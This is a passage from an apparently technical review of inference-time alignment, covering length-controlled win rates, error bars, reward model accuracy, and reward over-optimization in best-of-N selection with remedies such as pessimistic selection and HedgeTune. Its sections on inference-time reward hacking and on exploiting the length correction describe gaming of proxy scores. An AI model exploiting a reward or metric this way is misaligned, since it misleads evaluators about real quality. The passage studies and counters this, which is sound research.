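P(new response preferred) = sigmoid(a + b · tanh(length gap / s) + c)

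Here a represents the difference in quality between the two models, b the effect of length, and c the difficulty of the request. The length gap is the new response's length minus the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of these gaps. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to extremely long changes the prediction little. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

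For example, suppose a and c add up to −0.4 for one request, b is 0.8, and the new response is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.61, and the model predicts a 55% chance that the judge prefers the new response. Without the length term, the prediction is 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by adding one sentence to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when the sentence asked for brevity to 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. The length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. In comparisons of sampling methods, a preference statement or a revision prompt that asks for detail could likewise produce a large gain in raw win rate with no other improvement.

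Length explains only part of the gain from best-of-N in at least one case. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, best-of-16 raised the Samba-CoE system's raw win rate from 21.8% to 27.0% and its length-controlled win rate from 27.6% to 31.5%. In other cases, correcting for length removes most of the gain. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two language models trained with different reward models. The one trained with their reward model won 58.5% of comparisons before the correction and 51.4% after it.

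Correcting for length can also reverse a ranking. In Ye and Ng's comparison using 16 responses per prompt from Gemma-2-9B, random sampling had a slightly higher raw win rate than PRS (44.5% to 43.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (55.1% to 58.4%).

The correction doesn't address a judge's preference for lists or for its own writing. It can also fail if a method's responses are nearly always longer than the opponent's, because the data then contain few examples that could separate the effect of length from that of quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this, and suggests prompting the model for some shorter or longer answers to supply the missing examples. The correction can also be exploited. When Dubois and colleagues cut all but the especially good GPT-4 answers to a few characters, the length-controlled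 win rate was 12.2%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%.

A length-controlled win rate also may not measure what the user cares about. It estimates which response the judge would prefer if both were equally long. When a user asks for a concise answer about timelines, brevity is part of the quality, and the correction ignores it. Giving the judge that request and reporting the average lengths would be more informative.

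### How many prompts are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts that could have been in it. If a method wins a share p of n comparisons, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. These are the values for a win rate near 50%:

| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
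|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.2 | 46% to 54% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 1.8 | 47% to 53% |

Qiu and colleagues' length-controlled result of 51.4% on 805 prompts is therefore consistent with no difference, whereas 58.5% would be very unlikely by chance. The formula slightly overstates the error when the judge returns probabilities or gives half points for ties, because these scores vary less than wins and losses.

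The comparison is harder when two methods are each judged against a common opponent. On AlpacaEval, PRS leads random sampling by 3.8 points, with 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B. If we treat the two results as win rates on separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 8.4 points, which includes zero. But both methods answered the same prompts, and both probably did well on the easy ones. Miller recommends computing the difference for each prompt and then the standard error of the mean difference. If the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to between 0.5 and 7.1 points and exclude zero. Ye and Ng do not report the correlation.

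Some of their other gaps are much smaller. On Arena-Hard with 16 responses, PRS led random sampling by 0.3 points with Llama-3.1-70B and by 0.2 with Qwen2-72B, and gaps that small could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that PRS led in all twelve of their comparisons on Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval. These comparisons share prompts, so they are not independent, but chance alone would rarely put the same method ahead every time.

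Related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. The same problem affects personalization tests, such as that of EXACT, which used 15 requests from each of 10 users. If all 150 comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 4 points. If each user's results all went the same way, there would effectively be only 10 observations, and the standard error would be about 16 points.

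Researchers can also reduce the error by running a method several times on each prompt, but this doesn't remove the error that comes from their choice of prompts. In one of Miller's examples, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, while using twice as many questions cuts it in half. Both options double the number of responses in a best-of-16 experiment, so adding new prompts is usually the better choice.

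### What a fair comparison holds equal

A budget can be measured in complete responses, tokens, reward scores, arithmetic operations or waiting time. The table gives three of these measures, and the number of steps that must run in sequence, for methods from earlier sections. Each response is assumed to have 250 tokens, and each explanation, critique or set of instructions 150.

| Method | Complete responses | Tokens written | Reward scores | Steps in sequence |
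|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 32 | 8,000 | 32 | 1 |
| PRS(16,16) | 32 | 8,150 | 32 | 3 |
| TPO, 5 responses in each of 3 rounds | 15 | 4,350 | 15 | 7 |
| Speculative rejection, starting 64 | 8 | 7,500 | 120 | 1, with pauses for scoring |
| ARGS, 10 candidates per token | 1 | 250 | 2,500 | 1, with a pause at every token |

ARGS generates the fewest responses but computes the most reward scores. TPO generates about half as many tokens as best-of-32 but has to run seven steps in sequence. Waiting time may matter most for a chat service, while a developer who generates training data overnight may care only about total computation.

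Scoring the responses can take a large part of that computation. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. If the prompt has 50 tokens, best-of-32 generates 8,000 tokens and the reward model reads 9,600. If the two models are the same size, scoring takes more arithmetic than generation but much less time, because the reward model can process all the tokens of a response at once. If a 70-billion-parameter model generates the responses and an 8-billion-parameter model scores them, scoring adds only about 14% to the arithmetic of generation.

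The fairest way to compare two methods is to choose one of these resources, give both methods the same amount of it, and repeat the comparison at several budgets. The baseline should be random sampling with a prompt that includes the same preference statement and any general advice in the other method's prompts, and it should use the same reward model.

### Does a more accurate reward model select better responses?

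Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test questions on which it gives the best response the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that this works well for general tasks. It used each of 113 reward models, many of them trained for the study, to select from 16 responses by an 8-billion-parameter model to mathematics, programming, factual questions and general requests. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance on these tasks.

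The link is much less clear for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for general quality, but on a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the first kind averaged almost 5 and the second about 1.5.

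The most accurate reward model reached 75.94% in its best category, where guessing would give 50%. In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user. They could still beat guessing because many personal wishes overlap with general quality, and because the annotators had rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. Given a list of the user's wishes, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, so most of the difficulty lies in knowing what the user wants. Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt made the reward models less accurate, but it generally helped to have a separate model first turn those questions into a list of likely wishes.

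Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six of the reward models for best-of-16. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model from 2024, wrote the responses, and a larger Qwen model judged the selected ones against the user's list. The average score was 0.136 without selection. These are the results with it, averaged over the three categories of question:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|
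| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 |

The least accurate reward model came second in best-of-16. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.257, and six models ranked at random would match at least this well about a third of the time. This result doesn't support Ma, Gao and colleagues' description of accuracy on their benchmark as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model performs in use. They note that each accuracy comes from roughly 1,000 pairs per category, which makes the individual accuracies precise but doesn't make up for having only six models. Their benchmark did predict the results better than two older personalized ones, which had correlations of 0.086.

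The judge is unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, although it was validated on an easier task than the one it was used for. It agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs contrast an answer that follows the user's list with one written to avoid it. Sixteen attempts by the same small model differ much less. The same shift affected the reward models, which went from scoring polished answers by Gemini 3 Flash to scoring weak ones by a model with half a billion parameters. A reward model that is good at comparing the first kind may be poor at comparing the second. A developer can test for this by having people compare some of the reference model's own responses and checking how often the reward model agrees with them.

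## Why can reward rise while quality falls?

A reward model can rank most pairs of typical responses as people would and still be wrong about the one that best-of-N returns. That response has the highest of N scores, which may be because it is good or because its score is inflated. A larger N tends to produce better responses, but also larger scoring errors. In reward over-optimization, these errors outweigh the gains in quality, so the proxy reward (the score used for selection) keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

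### Two kinds of scoring error

Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The best of 16 responses then has an expected score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. The best of 64 has an expected score of 3.31, of which 1.66 is quality. Half of each gain in score is error, but expected quality never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that quality never falls for normal errors of any size, which change only the share of the gain that is quality.

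Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Suppose the scores are accurate except for one response in 1,000, which is bad (quality −3) but scores higher than all the others.

| N | Chance of returning the bad response | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 |
| 64 | 6% | 2.01 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.70 |

A test on typical pairs would almost never reveal this flaw, because only about one pair in 500 includes such a response.

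### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the fall in quality directly is expensive because people would have to judge responses at many values of N. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Each smaller model then selected responses, which the gold model scored. The responses came from GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters.

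For best-of-N, the average gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from N with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later showed to be an upper bound. The constants α and β depend on the proxy: α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how fast the errors catch up. The gold reward is zero for a single response, and its unit is one standard deviation.

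With α = 1 and β = 0.3, chosen here for illustration, the curve gives:

| N | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Best-of-1,000 is no better here than best-of-5. Any N from 16 to 128 comes within 4% of the peak, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is loses little by choosing a small N. A better reward model that halved β would double the peak's height and move it from 43 samples to about 180,000.

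Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The larger language model gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

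Unlike people, the gold model labelled every pair consistently. It also had the same architecture as the proxies, so they may have missed some of the same flaws. Both differences from human judges could make real over-optimization worse than the curve suggests. Selection does help at small N when people are the judges, and OpenAI found that even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the responses.

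### Falling accuracy on school mathematics

When problems have known answers, quality can be measured without a gold model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, from October 2026, tested three language models on GSM8K, with 512 stored solutions to each of 1,319 problems. OASST-RM-2.1, an older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, selected the solutions. As N increased, the average reward of the selected solution kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For the strongest language model, Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was highest at N = 1.

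The study repeated the test with a newer reward model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2. This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, between one response and best-of-256:

| Language model | OASST-RM-2.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the newer reward model, best-of-256 helped all three language models, so whether N = 256 is too large depends mainly on the reward model. The older reward model hurt stronger language models more, probably because most of their solutions were already right, so poor selection could replace more right answers with wrong ones.

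### What fools a scorer

Errors can cause trouble if they all favour the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that bold text and lists became more common in the selected responses as N grew.

A small preference for formatting is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose 20% of answers to the timeline question use a bulleted list, and true quality follows the same standard normal distribution with or without a list. The reward model scores each answer by its true quality but adds one point for a list. About one in 20 answers scores above 2, and 64% of those have a list. About one in 180 scores above 3, and 81% of those have a list. With a large N, a user who asked for a short paragraph would therefore usually get bullet points, even though the average reward would keep rising.

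### Limiting how much selection can favour one response

In best-of-N, N controls both how many responses the system samples and how much it relies on the scorer, because selection can make no response more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. Several remedies control the two separately.

Sriraman and Block propose a regularized best-of-N, meaning one that limits how far the output can move from the reference model. It has a second setting, M:

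1. The language model draws N responses, and the reward model ranks them.
2. The system returns one at random from the top N/M.

With N = 1,000 and M = 32, the method chooses among about the top 32 responses. In the example with one bad response in 1,000, it returns that response about 3% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. But best-of-32 also returns the bad response about 3% of the time, with far fewer samples. The method's advantage is that it protects against setting N too high, since extra samples no longer increase the trust placed in the scorer. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where this protection isn't needed. The early-stopping threshold rule described above has the same effect if it accepts any response in the top 1/M.

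Soft best-of-N also chooses at random, but gives high scores more weight. It returns each response with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is that response's reward. This is the temperature formula for tokens applied to whole responses, with λ in place of 1/T. Suppose four responses have rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 1. With λ = 1, the first has an 81% chance of being returned. At λ = 0, all four are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N.

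Huang and colleagues use a different weighting, which they call inference-time pessimism because it assumes that a high score for a rare response may be wrong:

1. The language model draws N responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The system finds the cutoff c at which max(0, r − c)/β averages 1 over the responses.
3. It goes through a set of responses in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, r − c), and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more random response.

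For the same four rewards and β = 2, the cutoff is 0 and the chances of selecting each response are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, if we ignore the fallback in the last step. A smaller β gives the scorer more influence. At β = 1, the cutoff rises to 1 and the chances become 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%.

The weights in pessimistic selection grow in proportion to the reward, whereas those in soft best-of-N grow exponentially. If an error raises the top response's reward from 4 to 8, the chance of selecting that response rises from 50% to 87.5% under pessimistic selection with β = 2, and from 81% to 99.6% under soft best-of-N with λ = 1. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 0.5, pessimistic selection can make a response at most about 20 times as likely as it was under the base model, however large N is.

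Huang and colleagues compared pessimistic selection with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, on three sets of questions with four reward models. Pessimistic selection had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, but many differences were within the margin of error. The benefit was clearest with weak reward models. With an OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%. With the best reward model on GSM8K, best-of-N was slightly ahead. The comparison favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues chose its β for the best result but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

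### Finding the right setting

All these methods need a setting that depends on how wrong the reward model is, and its own scores cannot reveal that. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which finds the setting from a calibration set:

1. The developer collects responses that have both a proxy reward and a true reward, for example from a much larger reward model.
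2. HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards to ranks between 0 and 1.
3. It calculates how the expected true reward would change with a small increase in N, or in λ for soft best-of-N.
4. It finds the setting at which that change is zero.

The last step assumes there is only one such setting. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the true reward under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows, but the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a response is good if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good response is 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. That is plausible for many reward models, but calculating the expected true reward at a range of settings would be safer than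 searching for a single zero.

Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring ones. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ had a 10% higher expected true reward than best-of-N from about 50 samples onward. They then trained small proxies on a gold model's labels, as Gao and colleagues had done, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. When best-of-N over-optimized, a tuned λ kept the true reward near its peak. When the proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

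HedgeTune needs true rewards for many responses, but a working service may have feedback on only one response per prompt. BoN-DR, the method in the October 2026 study, can use such logs to estimate how well each N would have done:

1. For each logged prompt, the language model draws a pool of new responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The pool shows how the logged response ranks, and therefore how much more or less often best-of-N would return it than the reference model does.
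3. A separate model predicts the true reward of the responses that best-of-N would select from the pool.
4. BoN-DR corrects this prediction with the logged feedback, giving more weight to responses that best-of-N would return more often.

When no scores tie, the weight is N·uᴺ⁻¹, where u is the logged response's rank. A response with rank 0.9 has weight 3.8 at N = 8 but only 0.08 at N = 64, because best-of-64 usually returns something ranked higher. The same pool can be used for every N. The correction keeps the estimate accurate on average even if the predicted rewards are wrong.

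A developer can pick the N with the highest estimate, or follow a cautious rule that requires evidence of improvement over a single response. Under the cautious rule, the developer calculates a lower confidence limit for each N's improvement and picks the N with the highest limit, or N = 1 if no limit is above zero.

For Qwen3.5-4B and OASST-RM-2.1, where any N above 1 was harmful, always using N = 256 reduced accuracy by 1.50 points. Picking the highest estimate reduced it by 0.82 points on average and did harm in 73% of 100 trials. The cautious rule reduced it by 0.19 points and did harm in 14% of trials, more than the 5% limit guaranteed in theory with unlimited data. The confidence limits are unreliable at large N because few logged responses rank high enough to count. At N = 256, the 3,973 logged prompts carried about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones.

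The cautious rule also misses some of the available improvement when the scorer is good. With Skywork-Reward-V2, it gained 2.2 of the 3.1 points available for Qwen3.5-4B. For requests without an answer key, the study shows how to apply BoN-DR to logged choices between two responses to estimate how often best-of-N would beat an ordinary response, but it did not test this version.

### Is best-of-N good enough?

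Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do worse than pessimistic selection, even with the ideal N. This is compatible with Sriraman and Block's proof, described earlier, that a well-chosen N makes best-of-N close to optimal, because success and error are defined differently in the two proofs.

Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward. They assume that the reward model's scores differ from the true rewards by a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's typical responses. They compare each method with a better model that the reference model covers well on average, although the better model may write some responses far more often than the reference model does. In the worst case, tuned best-of-N falls short of the better model by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), while pessimistic selection falls short by an amount proportional to ε. If rewards run from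 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, before constant factors. Pessimistic selection needs somewhat more samples.

Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate against an ordinary response, and error by how often the reward model misranks typical pairs of responses. Multiplying every score by ten would not change this error, but it would change the error that Huang and colleagues measure.

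A selection method can have a high win rate and still lower the average value of the answers. Suppose a typical answer is worth 5, and the method returns an answer worth 6 in 99% of cases and a harmful one worth −100 in the other 1%. Its win rate is 99%, but its average is 4.94, which is worse than not selecting at all. Huang and colleagues' proof relies on rare responses with large errors, like the harmful answer here, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that pessimistic selection can have a much lower win rate than their own method.

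The choice between the proofs therefore depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Win rate is a reasonable measure for the timeline question, where a bad answer wastes a minute. Average true reward is better for medical advice, where one dangerous answer can outweigh many small improvements.

Neither proof is very informative about how well best-of-N works with current reward models. Sriraman and Block's limit on the harm from scoring errors is, up to a constant factor, N·ε·log(1/ε), where ε is now the share of typical pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. For N = 16, this is 0.74 if the reward model errs on 1% of pairs and 5.5 if it errs on 25%, which is close to how often reward models disagree with people. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the second figure provides no guarantee. Best-of-N works better in practice than in this worst case because real errors seldom all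 favour the same top responses.

The experiments don't settle the dispute either. Huang and colleagues tested mainly on questions with right and wrong answers, where their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. A fair test would tune both methods and use open-ended responses of widely varying quality.

### Preferences that no score can represent

The scores discussed so far were inaccurate, but sometimes no accurate score exists. Suppose the timeline question has three possible answers: a concise one, one with references and one with pictures. A third of users rank them in that order. Another third rank references first, then pictures, then concision, and the rest rank pictures first, then concision, then references. Two thirds of users then prefer the concise answer to the one with references, two thirds prefer the one with references to the one with pictures, and two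 thirds prefer the one with pictures to the concise one. No reward model can match all three majorities, because it would have to score the concise answer higher than itself.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. Their method, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

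1. The language model draws N responses.
2. The preference model compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons for N = 64.
3. A standard optimization method finds probabilities for the N responses such that no single response would beat a random choice from them more than half the time.
4. The system returns a response drawn with those probabilities.

These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In the three-answer example, each answer gets a probability of one third. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, reaches nearly the same result through repeated small updates and is faster when N is large.

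Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same language model and on the same data. They then selected from 128 responses to each prompt in a set of general requests from HelpSteer2. A separate language model compared the results with responses that people had preferred. The win rate was 47% without selection, 64% for best-of-N and 68% for Best-of-Nash. The study's main tests used 100 prompts per dataset, so the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

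Even if Best-of-Nash's gain is real, most of it may come from comparing responses in pairs. A simpler method, which returned the response with the highest average chance of beating the others, trailed Best-of-Nash by only 0.9 to 3.1 points on three datasets. On one of them, a check found that the simpler method's choice beat every other response in 74% of cases. Best-of-Nash returns the same response whenever this happens, so circular preferences could have mattered in at most about a quarter of those cases.

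The theoretical guarantee is also weak for long text. It bounds how badly the method can lose to any other response, but the bound grows with the inverse probability of the least likely response. That inverse is enormous for paragraph-long answers, so the guarantee is useful only when few answers are possible. The method can also be skewed by the same biases as best-of-N. If the preference model favours bulleted lists, for example, those lists will win the method's comparisons too.

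In the timeline example, the circle appears only because the reward model combines three groups of users. Within each group, the preferences have a clear order that a score can represent. A preference statement that identifies the user's group to the scorer would serve everyone better than a random choice among the three answers.

### Do revision and token guidance make it worse?

KL divergence alone is not enough to tell whether a method has over-optimized its reward model, because methods over-optimize at different amounts of divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve quality and to over-optimize. Greedy decoding uses no reward model, so it cannot exploit one, but it can still diverge much further from ordinary sampling than best-of-N does. If the most probable token has a probability of one half at each of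 128 steps, greedy decoding has a divergence of 89 nats, compared with at most 3.2 for best-of-64.

Comparing true quality at the same proxy reward is more informative. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning were fairly similar by this measure, although reinforcement learning gained less true quality at first and reached a higher peak.

The earlier results on revision and token guidance don't allow this comparison, but they show that both can over-optimize. Token guidance showed signs of it in Wang and colleagues' tests of ARGS and in the Pref-LaMP titles, and revision showed signs of it in Ye and colleagues' translation tests of PRS.

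Token guidance may be more vulnerable because it often relies on scores for unfinished text, which ordinary reward models never learned to judge, and because it can repeat the same error at every token. In revision, if an inflated score makes a poor draft the winner, every revision starts from that draft, whereas an error in one independent sample doesn't affect the others.

How a method picks its final answer can matter as much as how it generates candidates. On GSM8K, QAlign kept improving while best-of-N got worse with the same reward model, possibly because QAlign picks its answer by majority vote.
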